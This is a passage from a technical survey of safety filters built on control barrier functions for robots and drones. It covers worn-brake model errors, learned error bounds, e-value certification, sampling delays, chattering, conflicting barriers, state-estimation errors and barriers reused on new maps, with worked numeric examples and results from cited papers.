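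The filter causes this concentration of failures. It intervenes mostly near the edge of the safe set, so a robot with an aggressive planner spends much of its time there, where a learned barrier is most likely to be wrong.

More state variables make the problem worse. If the safe set is a ball in 12 dimensions, the outermost 0.08% of its radius contains about 1% of its volume. A barrier could therefore violate the condition all along the edge of the safe set and still satisfy a 1% limit on violations by volume.

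The fraction of violating states also depends on where the samples come from. If an engineer doubles the sampled area by adding open floor far from any obstacle, the fraction roughly halves, but the robot is no safer near the obstacle. The fraction can also overstate the risk, when most violations lie at speeds the robot never reaches.

Sampling whole trajectories avoids part of the problem. Each of Lin and Bansal's samples is a starting state and the complete simulated run from it, so their ε limits the fraction of runs that fail within the simulated time. But this limit applies only to the simulated controller. For the drifting point, a controller that always pushes towards zero at full strength fails only from starts with |x| > 0.5, which make up 0.5% of the candidate's safe set. With the filter and the outward planner, the failure rate is 100%. A useful test must therefore simulate the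 planner and filter the robot will use, from the starting states it will meet. Any errors in the robot's model will also affect the simulation.

### Certifying every state around a simulated run

A simulated run can also support a proof for all the states near its start. In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) do this for tasks with a goal. They train a network to identify the reach-avoid set, the states from which the robot can reach its target without breaking a constraint, even under the worst disturbance within a stated limit. The network makes mistakes, and in a simulated two-drone race with 12 state variables, only 89% of runs that started in the learned set succeeded.

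Their first method uses Lipschitz constants to certify a ball of starting states with radius r.

1. From the centre of the ball, simulate the learned controller for T steps without disturbances, and record its commands.
2. For each step t, compute how far any other run with the same commands could be from the simulated one. If it starts in the ball and each disturbance is at most D, the distance is at most

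   Δ_t = Lᵗr + (1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹)L_d D,

   where L and L_d limit how strongly one step magnifies a difference in state or disturbance.
3. Reduce the safety margin at each step by the most that it could change over the distance Δ_t, and do the same for the measure of having reached the target. If the run still reaches the target, and its safety margin stays positive until then, every state in the ball belongs to the reach-avoid set.

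This is quick but can be very conservative, because Δ_t may grow exponentially. With L = 1.1 and no disturbance, a ball's radius grows from 0.1 to 0.42 after 15 steps and to 1.7 after 30.

The second method encloses the possible states more tightly, using linear upper and lower bounds on the motion. At each step, it searches this enclosure for the state with the smallest safety margin and the one furthest from satisfying the target condition. Both searches are second-order cone programs, which are convex problems that solvers can solve to the global optimum. This method takes longer than the first but can certify more states.

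Both methods are fast enough to run online at 10 Hz, certifying a ball of radius 0.1 around the robot's current state. The certificate can therefore still cover the robot's true state when the state estimate is slightly wrong. Offline, the engineer certifies a whole region, such as the space in front of the gate that the drones fly through, by choosing states whose balls cover the region and certifying each ball.

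The computation for one ball grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, but the number of balls grows exponentially. Covering a cube one unit wide in all 12 variables with balls of radius 0.1 takes 18¹² balls, or about 10¹⁵, by the spacing rule above. Offline certification is therefore practical only for small regions or regions where few variables vary.

In simulations with random disturbances, every sampled run from the states certified by the second method succeeded, both in the drone race and in a highway overtaking task with ten state variables. In the overtaking task, 99.2% of runs from the learned set had succeeded. Two other learned controllers succeeded in 97% and 99% of runs from the certified states in the drone race. They could fail because the certificate guarantees only that a safe sequence of commands exists, and a given controller may not find one. Li and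 colleagues also flew real drones from 50 certified starting states. Their guarantee is deterministic, but it requires a correct model, true Lipschitz constants and disturbances within the stated limit.

Smith and colleagues make the method less conservative by replacing the Lipschitz bound on the motion with a sampled one. They simulate many random pairs of nearby starting states under the same commands and record the largest separation at each step. They use these separations in place of Δ_t, so the guarantee becomes probabilistic and depends on how they drew the pairs.

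During operation, their program tries to extend the certified region near the robot. It draws random starting states from a ball on the region's edge and simulates a run from each. If any run fails, the program shrinks the ball to exclude that starting state and draws a new batch. It repeats this until a batch has no failures or it reaches its limit on attempts. Repeated testing again weakens the stated confidence. Smith and colleagues count only the final batch as verification and leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work. They tested the method on a simulated drone race with 12 state variables.

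## What happens when the robot differs from its model?

Suppose the robot approaching the wall has worn brakes and can decelerate at only 1.5 m/s², but its barrier still uses 2 m/s². At 1 m from the wall and 2 m/s, the barrier h = d − v²/(2a) is zero, so the model predicts that full braking will stop the robot just as it reaches the wall. The real robot needs 1.33 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 1 m/s.

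A wrong model does not always cause an accident, because a small γ leaves some braking in reserve. In the earlier example, the robot starts at 2 m and 2 m/s, and here the planner keeps commanding constant speed. With γ = 1, the filter begins to brake at once and never commands more than about 1.2 m/s², so the worn brakes make no difference. With γ = 5, the filter does not intervene until h has fallen to 0.4, then brakes harder and harder. With 0.82 m still to go, it needs more than the 1.5 m/s² that the worn brakes can deliver, and the robot hits the wall at about 0.7 m/s.

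Kim, Kee and Panagou (2024), in *Learning to Refine Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, train an ensemble of networks to choose such rates while a robot drives, and discard choices for which the ensemble's predictions are too uncertain. They leave the robot's model unchanged. The methods below deal with the model error itself, which enters the equation of motion as an extra term w:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + w.

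For the worn brakes, w is an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² towards the wall under full braking, and zero for any braking command of 1.5 m/s² or less.

### A worst-case margin

The error changes ḣ by ∇h·w. If an engineer knows that the size of w never exceeds D, this term is at least −D‖∇h‖, so the filter can enforce

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u − D‖∇h(x)‖ ≥ −α(h(x)).

Any command that meets this condition also meets the original barrier condition on the real robot. For the robot approaching the wall, only the acceleration is uncertain, so the margin is Dv/a. With D = 0.5 and γ = 1, when the robot is 2 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, the filter requires braking at 1.5 m/s² instead of 1 m/s².

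Closer to the wall the condition becomes impossible to meet. At 2 m/s the margin is 0.5, and full braking in the model only just keeps h constant, so the QP has no solution once h is below 0.5. The old barrier still classifies those states as safe. The engineer has to rebuild it from the braking that the robot certainly has:

h = d − v²/(2 × 1.5).

Full braking keeps this h from falling even in the worst case, so the QP has a solution throughout the safe set. But the robot must now approach more slowly, even when its brakes work perfectly. At 1 m from the wall, the highest permitted speed drops from 2 to 1.73 m/s. If the engineer allows for a 1 m/s² loss of braking, it drops to 1.41 m/s, and for a possible loss of 2 m/s², no speed towards the wall is safe.

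### Guaranteeing a slightly larger set

Input-to-state safety gives up the exact safe set. It guarantees instead that the robot stays in a larger set, whose excess grows with the disturbance and vanishes without one. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* is the title of a 2018 paper that defines barriers of this kind, and *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies them to humanoids. The version in Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, has the condition

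L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)) + ‖L_g h(x)‖²/ε,

with a positive constant ε. The disturbance must act like an error in the command, so that the robot executes u + w. If w never exceeds W, it lowers ḣ by at most ‖L_g h‖W. Completing the square shows that, for any number z,

z²/ε − zW ≥ −εW²/4.

With z = ‖L_g h‖, this gives ḣ ≥ −α(h) − εW²/4 on the disturbed robot. For α(h) = γh, the right side reaches zero at h = −εW²/(4γ), so h cannot fall below that value. The filter does not use W, and an engineer needs it only to calculate how far outside the original set the robot might go.

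Alan and colleagues test this on the same model as the robot at the wall, but with unlimited braking, h = d − v, and a disturbance of 3 sin t added to the command. With the original controller, the state periodically leaves the safe set. The theorem guarantees that h never falls below −2.25 with ε = 1, or below −0.225 with ε = 0.1. In the simulation with ε = 0.1, the state stayed inside the original set. However, the correction here is a constant extra braking command of 1/ε, so a robot that would have come to rest 1 m from the wall settles around 2 m away with ε = 1 and around 11 m away with ε = 0.1.

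To limit this drawback, Alan and colleagues let ε grow with h, so the correction is strong near the edge and weak far from it. This doesn't help a robot whose motors are already at their limit. For the stopping-distance barrier, full braking at h = 0 gives ḣ = 0 in the model, but the new condition requires ḣ to be positive whenever the robot is moving, so an engineer would again have to reserve some braking when designing the barrier.

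### Learning the error

A robot can measure part of its model error by comparing its actual motion with the predicted motion. A common tool for this is the Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from noisy samples and gives a standard deviation with each prediction. This standard deviation is small near the data and large elsewhere.

Mesbahi and Pasumarti (2025), in *Set Learning for Black-Box Systems via Dual Gaussian Process Control Barrier Functions*, a student project, write out the resulting filter. With μ(x) for the predicted error and Σ(x) for its covariance, the condition is

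∇h·(f + μ + gu) − √β ‖Σ^(1/2)∇h‖ ≥ −α(h).

The learned μ corrects the model, so the margin now covers only the remaining uncertainty. Suppose braking tests give a predicted loss of 0.5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.05, and √β = 2. The filter allows for a loss of 0.6 m/s². If the engineer had previously allowed for 1 m/s², the permitted speed at 1 m rises from 1.41 to 1.67 m/s.

The multiplier √β determines whether the limit has a proof behind it. The theorem that Mesbahi and Pasumarti use sets

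β = 2B + 300 I log³(t/δ)

for t samples and confidence 1 − δ, where I measures how much the samples can reveal about the function. B is a known limit on how large and how irregular the error function may be, as measured by the kernel, the formula that defines which functions the model considers plausible. For 2,500 samples at 95% confidence, √β is over 600 even if I is only 1. A margin of 600 standard deviations would leave most robots unable to move, and a hand-picked multiplier such as 2 does not inherit the theorem's probability.

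The worn brakes also violate the theorem's assumptions. Their deceleration matches the command up to 1.5 m/s² and then stops increasing, so their response has a kink, but the most common kernel, the squared exponential, allows only perfectly smooth functions. The error also depends on the command, whereas Mesbahi and Pasumarti model it as a function of the state alone. If the robot has only braked gently, it has measured zero error at every speed, so the model's standard deviation shrinks even at speeds where the first emergency stop will go wrong.

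In their simulation of a point pushed by wind, the learned filter kept all eight runs safe, while a hand-written barrier with too small an error limit kept five of eight safe. Eight successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 31% at 95% confidence. The researchers also learned the barrier from data but developed no guarantee for learning both together.

### When the filter changes its own data

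Neural networks can represent more complicated errors than a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, but their predictions don't include a standard deviation. Conformal prediction can bound their error if the held-out data and the new data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. A running filter breaks this assumption because the robot drives faster and closer to obstacles when the filter's margin shrinks, so earlier errors may no longer represent new ones.

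*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, October 2026) gives recent errors more weight. Despite the title, its barrier is a hand-written distance function, and a neural network predicts the model error. The network trains on recent flight data and is updated about twice a second. Ten times a second, a separate program compares the current network's predictions with the errors measured since the last network update and computes a limit D. The filter runs at 100 Hz and enforces the barrier condition for every model error within D of the network's prediction.

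The weights make the limit more current, but they do not restore the exact conformal guarantee when the distribution keeps changing. In simulation, with a target of 60%, the true error lay within the limit 57% to 67% of the time. The error exceeded the limit more often during roughly the first ten seconds, when the network had little data. Pan and colleagues chose 60% because a higher target made the robot too cautious at the start. None of the simulated runs entered the obstacle, but the limit can't explain this by itself, because the error may exceed it 40% of the time.

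Their measured errors are also approximate, since they come from differences between successive states. A second version replaces them with a bound derived from Lipschitz constants for the true error, the network and both trajectories. This version requires a bound, known in advance, on how fast the unknown error can change.

The simulated robot was a point with a commanded acceleration, whose reference path ran inside a spherical obstacle, so the filter had to hold it off continuously. In one test the model error alternately pulled the robot in and pushed it away. The results over ten runs were:

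| Filter | Time with h < 0 | Average distance from obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin | 0% | 1.59 m |
| Earlier adaptive method, tuned | 42.5% | 0.28 m |
| Network trained online | 0% | 0.36 m |
| Network trained beforehand | 0% | 0.16 m |
| Online network with Lipschitz-based limit | 0% | 2.62 m |

The earlier adaptive method models the error as a known matrix times a few unknown constants, so it cannot track an error that keeps changing. The version with the stronger theorem kept the robot further away than the worst-case margin did.

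Pan and colleagues then flew a 38-gram drone through a 7.6 m/s wind from three fans, with a target of 90%. The drone had to stay at least 1 m from the centres of two obstacles. Each row averages five flights.

| Filter | Lowest h | Time with h < 0 | Average distance from obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin | 0.02 | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Earlier adaptive method, constant error | −0.14 | 53% | 0.06 m |
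| Online network, training from 4 s of data | −0.23 | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Online network, training from 20 s of data | −0.01 | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Network trained beforehand, first stage | −0.03 | 0.41% | 0.14 m |

Here h is the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus 1, so −0.23 means the drone came about 12 cm too close. The learned filters were much safer than the earlier adaptive method and less cautious than the worst-case margin, but they did not always keep h positive. Waiting for more data before training the first network made a large difference.

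### Multiplying evidence for a smaller margin

Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, also published in October 2026, begin with a worst-case margin and reduce it only when the robot's own data justify this. They work in discrete time. A model f̂ predicts the next state, and the filter enforces

h(f̂(x_t, u_t)) − c_t ≥ (1 − γ)h(x_t),

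where c_t is the current margin. After each step, the software computes the barrier loss, the amount by which h fell short of its prediction:

Y_t = [h(f̂(x_t, u_t)) − h(x_{t+1})]₊.

If Y_t ≤ c_t, then h(x_{t+1}) is at least (1 − γ)h(x_t), so the real robot satisfies the barrier condition. In the worn-brakes example, suppose the robot brakes fully for one 0.1-second step, starting at a distance of 1 m and a speed of 2 m/s. The model predicts that h stays at zero, but the real h falls to −0.048 m, so the barrier loss is 4.8 cm.

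A smaller margin c is good enough if the exceedance risk, the probability that the next loss is larger than c, is below some level α. The software tests the opposite hypothesis, that the risk is α or more at every step. It keeps a number E, the evidence against this hypothesis, which starts at 1. After each step it multiplies E by

1 + λ(α − Z),

where Z is 1 if the loss exceeded c and 0 otherwise, and λ is a fixed gain. In the example that Trakas and colleagues give, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. Each step without an exceedance multiplies E by 1.05, and each exceedance multiplies it by 0.55. If the true risk is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, and for a higher risk it is less than 1. Under the hypothesis, then, E has no tendency to grow.

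By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the probability that E ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The test therefore rejects the hypothesis with confidence 1 − δ once E reaches 1/δ. For 95% confidence the threshold is 20, and 62 steps without an exceedance are enough, since 1.05⁶² is about 20.6. A single exceedance raises the total to 75 steps. The method is named after e-values, which are numbers whose expected value is at most 1 under a hypothesis.

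The ordinary counting rule would need only 29 clean samples for the same 10% limit, but it requires independent samples and a test length fixed in advance. With the e-value test, the software can check the evidence after every step and stop at any time. The samples may also depend on each other and on the filter's earlier decisions, because each factor only has to average at most 1 given the history so far. With the largest permitted gain, λ = 1/(1 − α), the e-value test also needs 29 clean steps, but a single exceedance permanently sets E to zero. Trakas and colleagues therefore average the evidence from several gains.

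The software tests a list of candidate margins at once and uses the smallest one available. A certificate shows only that the risk was below α at some moment during the test, and the risk may have grown since. For example, all 62 steps could be gentle driving, during which the worn brakes cause no loss. To use a certificate, the filter therefore needs a known limit on how much the risk can rise with changes in the state, the command and the disturbance. It deploys the margin only if α plus this limit is at most a second level, α₀. New tests start at regular intervals because old certificates stop qualifying as conditions change.

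This rule would exclude the dangerous certificate but also most of the useful ones for this robot. The worn brakes are perfectly predictable, so when the margin is small, the risk jumps from 0 to 1 as the command passes a certain strength, and no finite rate limits that jump. Trakas and colleagues' conditions for calculating the limit involve a random disturbance that spreads the losses out.

The tests used a simulated maze with walls and cones. The barrier was the clearance minus the stopping distance, and the only model error was a random displacement of up to 1 cm per step. The controller had the correct limits on this displacement and on how quickly its distribution could change. The table shows averages over 200 runs for α₀ = 0.3, α = 0.25 and δ = 0.2, with margins expressed as a share of the worst-case margin.

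| Filter | Average margin | Time to goal | Steps that broke the barrier condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 48.7 s | 24.9% |
| Worst-case margin | 1 | 54.4 s | 0% |
| Quantile tracking | 0.50 | 51.2 s | 8.0% |
| E-values, general risk limits | 0.97 | 54.4 s | 0.1% |
| E-values, risk limits from obstacle shapes | 0.52 | 51.3 s | 7.4% |

Quantile tracking raises the margin after each exceedance and lowers it otherwise, so that exceedances make up about 30% of steps in the long run. It performed almost as well as the best e-value version on these measures. But the estimated risk rose above 30% at some point in 65.5% of its runs, and in none of the e-value runs. Because quantile tracking controls only an average over time, long safe periods can offset dangerous ones. If the worn brakes cause exceedances only during rare emergency stops, it will lower the margin to zero between them.

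The e-value guarantee is also modest. With 80% confidence, the chance of breaking the barrier condition is at most 30% at every step. Trakas and colleagues use this to bound the probability of leaving the safe set during a run, but with these settings the bound reaches 100% after 12 steps, or 2.4 seconds. The robot can break the condition without leaving the set, and every simulated run with a certified margin reached the goal without touching an obstacle. Trakas and colleagues report no trial on a physical robot.

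The benefit also depends on the disturbance changing slowly. In a related setting, allowing its distribution to change ten times faster raised the average margin from 0.62 to 1.00 of its worst-case value. When possible increases in risk under the faster change were ignored, the risk exceeded its limit in 12% of runs.

### What has to be known before the robot moves

Each of these methods needs the engineer to supply something besides data to provide a safety limit. They differ in what the engineer must supply and in what happens once the filter's decisions influence the measurements.

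| Method | Known at the start | Effect of the filter on its own data |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin | Largest model error | None, since it uses no data |
| Input-to-state safety | Largest disturbance, to calculate the excess | None, since it uses no data |
| Gaussian process | Kernel, limit B and noise level | Guarantee survives, because it covers all states and times together |
| Weighted conformal limit | Lipschitz constants, in the stricter version | Coverage can fall below the stated level |
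| Quantile tracking | No error limit for the long-run average | Average survives, but individual steps have no limit |
| E-values | A safe worst-case margin and a limit on how fast risk can rise | Guarantee survives at every step |

The e-value method needs the same worst-case margin as the simplest filter, and that margin must leave a usable command at every state. For the robot at the wall, this again means designing the barrier for brakes weaker than 2 m/s². Only data from hard braking can then show that the caution was unnecessary. An engineer can collect this data with a few full stops on an open floor, where a longer stopping distance does no harm.

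## What else can break the guarantee while the filter runs?

A robot with perfect brakes and an exact model can still hit a wall because its computer sends commands only at intervals and its sensors only estimate the state. Two barriers may also require incompatible commands, and a learned barrier may allow a dangerous command.

### Late commands

Suppose a robot moving at 2 m/s is 1 m from the wall, where h = 0 and only immediate full braking can prevent a collision. If the braking command takes effect 50 ms late, the robot travels another 10 cm before it starts to slow, and it hits the wall at 0.63 m/s.

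Even without a delay, the computer checks the barrier condition only at the start of each time step and then holds the command for the rest of it. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive a stricter condition that covers the whole step. If a step lasts T seconds and the second derivative of h never drops below −M, then h changes by at least ḣT − ½MT² during the step. With signs changed so that positive h means safe, the filter enforces

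ḣ ≥ −(γ/T)h + ½MT, with γ between 0 and 1.

For the robot at the wall, M is twice the braking limit, or 4 m/s². With T = 0.05 s and γ = 1, the filter lets the robot hold a speed of 2 m/s only while h is at least 10.5 cm. The robot covers 10 cm of this in one step, and the other 0.5 cm allows for the change in ḣ during the step. At the edge of the safe set, the condition requires h to rise, but full braking only holds it constant, so the engineer again has to keep some braking in reserve.

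Earlier margins relied on Lipschitz constants and could be enormous. For a simulated wheeled robot that drives around an obstacle of radius 10, Breeden and colleagues computed the width of the strip inside the safe set that each condition may close off, in the same units as the radius:

| Basis of the margin | T = 0.1 s | T = 0.01 s | T = 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Lipschitz bound | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 |
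| Simplified Lipschitz bound | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| Second derivative of h | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

In a corridor 0.3 units wide, the robot got through only with the margin based on the second derivative.

Other methods change the barrier or the set instead. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) starts from a backup manoeuvre whose commands change only once per step, so the safe set accounts for commands being held between updates. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) allows small violations and proves that a slightly larger set stays invariant if the error from holding commands is small enough.

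### Chattering

A shorter time step does not always help. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, show this with a small drone that moves only up and down. Its barrier is

h = 1 − 1.31(z − 1.125)² − 4v²,

where z is the height in metres and v the vertical speed. The effect of thrust on ḣ is proportional to v, so L_g h is zero whenever the drone is momentarily at rest. At those states the filter lets any command through. In continuous time this is harmless, because the filter corrects the command as soon as the drone moves. A computer holds the command for a full step.

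Suppose the drone is at rest at the lower edge of the safe set, about 25 cm above the floor, and the controller asks for 5% less thrust than hovering needs. The filter passes the command on. After one step of 0.167 seconds, the value used in the experiment, the drone is sinking at 8 cm/s and h is −0.04. The filter then corrects, the speed returns to near zero, and the cycle can repeat, a rapid switching that engineers call chattering.

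On the real drone, the filtered thrust swung between 14% below and 37% above the thrust needed to hover, and the drone left the safe set. A simulated version with a one-millisecond time step also chattered and left its safe set.

Brunke and colleagues tried three repairs on the drone:

- They added a term to the QP that pulls the command towards a known safe one, here hovering thrust, as L_g h approaches zero. The drone stayed in the safe set, with much weaker chattering.
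- They rotated the safe set so that the filter was inactive only at states where the controller's own command was harmless. This stopped the chattering, but a rotated barrier may no longer be valid and needs a new check.
- They replaced the curved safe set with a smaller one bounded by five flat constraints, for which L_g h is never zero. The drone briefly left the smaller set but stayed inside the original one.

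The last two repairs require the engineer to know the states where L_g h is zero. Brunke and colleagues recommend the added term for systems with many state variables or learned components, where finding those states may take too much computation.

### Two valid barriers, no valid command

A robot avoiding several obstacles usually has one barrier for each, and the QP must satisfy all of their conditions at once. Breeden and Panagou (2022), in *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, give an example where this is impossible. In one case of it, a robot is 25 cm from a right-angled corner between two walls and heading straight into it at 1 m/s. The robot can accelerate by at most 1 m/s² forwards or backwards and, independently, by the same amount sideways.

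The robot could avoid either wall alone by braking fully and swerving away from it at full strength. Both barriers are valid and equal zero, so each classifies the state as safe. But no command satisfies both conditions, and the robot cannot stop in time by braking in a straight line, which takes 50 cm.

*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that the QP always has a solution for a certain class of constraints, but only if commands are unlimited. Breeden and Panagou account for command limits by designing each barrier for a smaller set of commands than the robot has. In the corner, each barrier could assume half-strength braking and half-strength swerving. The two swerves cancel and the two braking commands add up to full braking, which the robot can deliver. At 1 m/s, these barriers keep it at least 50 cm from the corner, exactly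 its stopping distance. When smaller command sets are not enough, their algorithm searches the states where the edges of several safe sets meet and removes those without a suitable command.

Many filters use a slack variable instead. This is an extra number δ that relaxes the constraint at a price:

minimise ½‖u − u_des‖² + pδ², subject to ḣ ≥ −α(h) − δ,

where p is a large penalty. The constraint now always has a solution, so the software never ends up without a command. But it no longer guarantees that h stays positive. With α(h) = γh, if δ never exceeds D, then h cannot drop below −D/γ. This is useful only if the engineer can bound δ in advance.

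In the corner, a QP with a slack variable δ for each wall divides the violation equally between the walls, and the robot brakes in a straight line and reaches the corner at 0.7 m/s. A large δ at least indicates that the constraints conflict, so the software can record it or trigger an emergency manoeuvre.

### Errors in the estimated state

The filter evaluates h at the estimated state, which may look safer than the true one. A camera that overestimates the distance to the wall by 10 cm has the same effect at the edge of the safe set as the 50 ms delay. Speed errors can be worse, since a robot that moves at 2 m/s but measures 1.8 m/s underestimates its stopping distance by 19 cm.

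Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin for this. If the estimate x̂ is within ε of the true state, the filter enforces

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u − ε(A + B‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

The constant A limits how fast L_f h and α(h) together can change with the state, and B does the same for L_g h. Any command that meets this condition also meets the ordinary one at every state within ε of the estimate. The condition includes a ‖u‖ term because the state also determines how strongly a command affects h, so an error in the estimate matters more when the command is large. This term turns the QP into a second-order cone program.

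If only the distance to the wall is uncertain, by up to 10 cm, the condition is the same as if the wall were 10 cm closer. With γ = 1, an estimated distance of 2 m and a speed of 2 m/s, the robot must brake at 1.1 m/s² instead of 1 m/s².

Dean and colleagues also calculate how much error a barrier tolerates at each state. The limit is higher where commands affect h strongly, or where the robot would be safe without any command. This calculation shows where a camera-based estimator needs more training images. In their error model, the error due to noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of nearby images, so halving it takes four times as many images.

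The researchers tested the method on a simulated Segway whose estimator had been trained on 800 images to infer position and tilt. The ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, and the robust one with ε = 0.2 kept it inside. The theorem did not strictly cover this run, because the largest error, 0.201, exceeded ε and the researchers had estimated the constants from slopes on a grid. In a later trial on a real Segway, *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) assumed an error of up to 0.4 m in the camera-based position estimate.

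Margins of this size can close a narrow passage. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) finds that robust barriers protect the original safe set only up to a critical level of error, and that filters tuned for large errors are very conservative when the actual error is small. *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, a master's thesis by van Dolderen (2025), uses the error bound that the estimator reports at each position, together with constants for the region the robot can reach in two steps. In simulation, this made the filter up to 68.5% less conservative than the method of Dean and colleagues, without collisions.

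Part of that gain comes from weakening the guarantee. When the robot gets stuck near a gap, the software discards the largest sampled slopes and lowers the speed limit. The worst-case proof applies only when the software keeps all the slopes, and even then the slopes come from sampled pairs of states.

The estimate can also cause chattering, because it jumps whenever a new measurement corrects it. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), which handles estimation error and command limits together, reports that an extra margin for these jumps helps prevent chattering at the edge.

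### When the learned barrier is too optimistic

The margins so far assume that h is correct. A learned barrier can overestimate safety in states unlike its training data, and a fixed threshold does not adjust for this. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, April 2026) adapts the threshold as the robot moves. Its method, ACoFi, uses a learned Hamilton-Jacobi value function computed from camera images. It either passes the planner's command or switches to a learned safe controller, instead of solving a QP.

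1. Before each step, the network predicts how safe the robot will be if it follows the planner's command.
2. After the step, the software evaluates the network at the new state and calculates how much the prediction overestimated safety.
3. It stores these overestimates and chooses a limit q that a fraction 1 − α_t of them do not exceed.
4. It passes the planner's next command only if the predicted safety is above a threshold that includes q.

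The number α_t changes with each result. The simulated car uses a target error rate of 20% and a learning rate of 0.05. With these settings, each overestimate larger than q counts as an error and lowers α_t by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious. Every other step raises α_t by 0.01, so the changes balance when one step in five is an error. If α_t starts at 0.2, the average error rate must be within three percentage points of the target after 600 steps.

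Like the quantile tracking in the maze experiment, this controls only a long-run average. The software also checks the network's prediction only against the same network's assessment one step later, so it cannot detect a hazard that the network misses both times. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee "soft" and do not certify the safe controller.

The table shows the average number of steps per run on which the learned safety value was below its limit. Runs lasted about 600 steps for the car and 1,000 for the harder task, in which a robot must reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles.

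| Simulation | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi, 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, same motion as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Car, random changes in speed and steering | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Robot among obstacles | 287 | 140 | 36 |

In the harder task, ACoFi used the safe controller about as often as the fixed threshold did, on roughly 42% of steps, so the improvement came from better timing. Both filters reduced the number of goals the robot reached, from 5.9 per run without a filter to 1.2 with either one. The numbers in the table measure violations as defined by the learned value function, not collisions.

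### Using a barrier in a new place

A barrier trained for one arrangement of obstacles does not guarantee safety in another. One remedy is to describe the robot's state relative to a single obstacle and reuse the barrier for each obstacle in a new map, as Derajić and colleagues did for pedestrians. Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, work out when this reuse is justified.

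The main requirement for a barrier that uses relative coordinates is that those coordinates and the command determine how the coordinates change next. For example, an aircraft approaching an obstacle from below can slow down only by cutting its thrust and letting gravity act, while one approaching from above can brake with its engines. If the coordinates omit the direction to the obstacle, the barrier cannot distinguish the two cases. In simulated fast approaches from below, an aircraft using such a barrier collided in 16 of the 65 runs where braking alone could have prevented a collision, compared with 5 when the barrier included the direction.

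If the requirement holds and the barrier satisfies its conditions throughout a region of relative coordinates, the barrier is valid in that region for every static, spherical obstacle in every map. The theorem assumes that one command can satisfy all the barriers, and it applies only until the robot leaves the checked region.

Counting the independent numbers needed to describe a scene shows in advance whether a barrier's coordinates may be missing information. The quadrotor's state has 12 variables, and a sphere adds four, for its position and radius. Moving the whole scene in any of three directions, or turning it about the vertical, changes nothing important, which removes four and leaves 12. Bhave and Khound's first set of coordinates had nine. It included how fast the drone was rotating but not the axis. At hover, the rotation speed is zero and its slope is undefined, so the barrier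 condition cannot account for the torque that would tilt the drone out of danger. Near the edge of the safe set, the barrier met the condition at only 69.6% of sampled hover states. A second set, measured in the drone's own frame, contained all 12 numbers, and its barrier met the condition at 99.1%.

Bhave and Khound call their check a statistical estimate because it does not cover the whole region. For two simpler vehicles, they drew small boxes of states at random and checked each with bound propagation. This proves the condition for every state in a box that passes, but not for the states between boxes. For the quadrotor, they tested only individual states. The 99.1% means that, with 95% confidence, at least 98.8% of such hover states meet the condition, but the theorem requires all of them to meet it.

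They then simulated the quadrotor from 576 starting points at rest, half on maps they had not used during development. With the barrier and QP alone, 5 runs ended in a collision, and the drone went at most 6.6 cm into an obstacle. The full controller adds a discrete-time check that simulates the proposed command for one 0.05-second step. One version also simulates 26 steps of braking afterward. The controller accepts the command if every barrier stays at zero or above. Otherwise it solves the QP again with larger margins, then tries the command with the largest margin, and finally brakes.

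With either version of the check, none of the 576 runs ended in a collision. The check and the brake intervened on 2% to 13% of steps, and no theorem covers them. A barrier still became negative in 27 of the 1,152 runs, and in some runs the drone came up to 25 cm inside the 40 cm safety margin around an obstacle. Sampling time was the main cause. The barrier condition held at every state the drone visited near the edge, but h could fall too far while the computer held a command. Conflicting barriers left the QP without a solution at only one time step in all 1,152 runs.

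The check could not replace the barrier. Without a barrier in the QP, 10 of 288 runs on the new maps ended in a collision when the longer check was used, and 23 did when the shorter one was used. A hand-designed barrier with the longer check also prevented all collisions in runs that started from rest, but it classified only 27 of 288 fast starts as safe, compared with 48 for the learned barrier. With either barrier, no run collided from a start that the barrier classified as safe. On more crowded maps, with six to ten obstacles, the learned barrier had one collision in 288 runs with the shorter check and none with the longer one.

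The check and the simulated drone used the same equations of motion. On a real drone, each predicted step would also contain model error.

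## What counts as a violation in a hardware trial?

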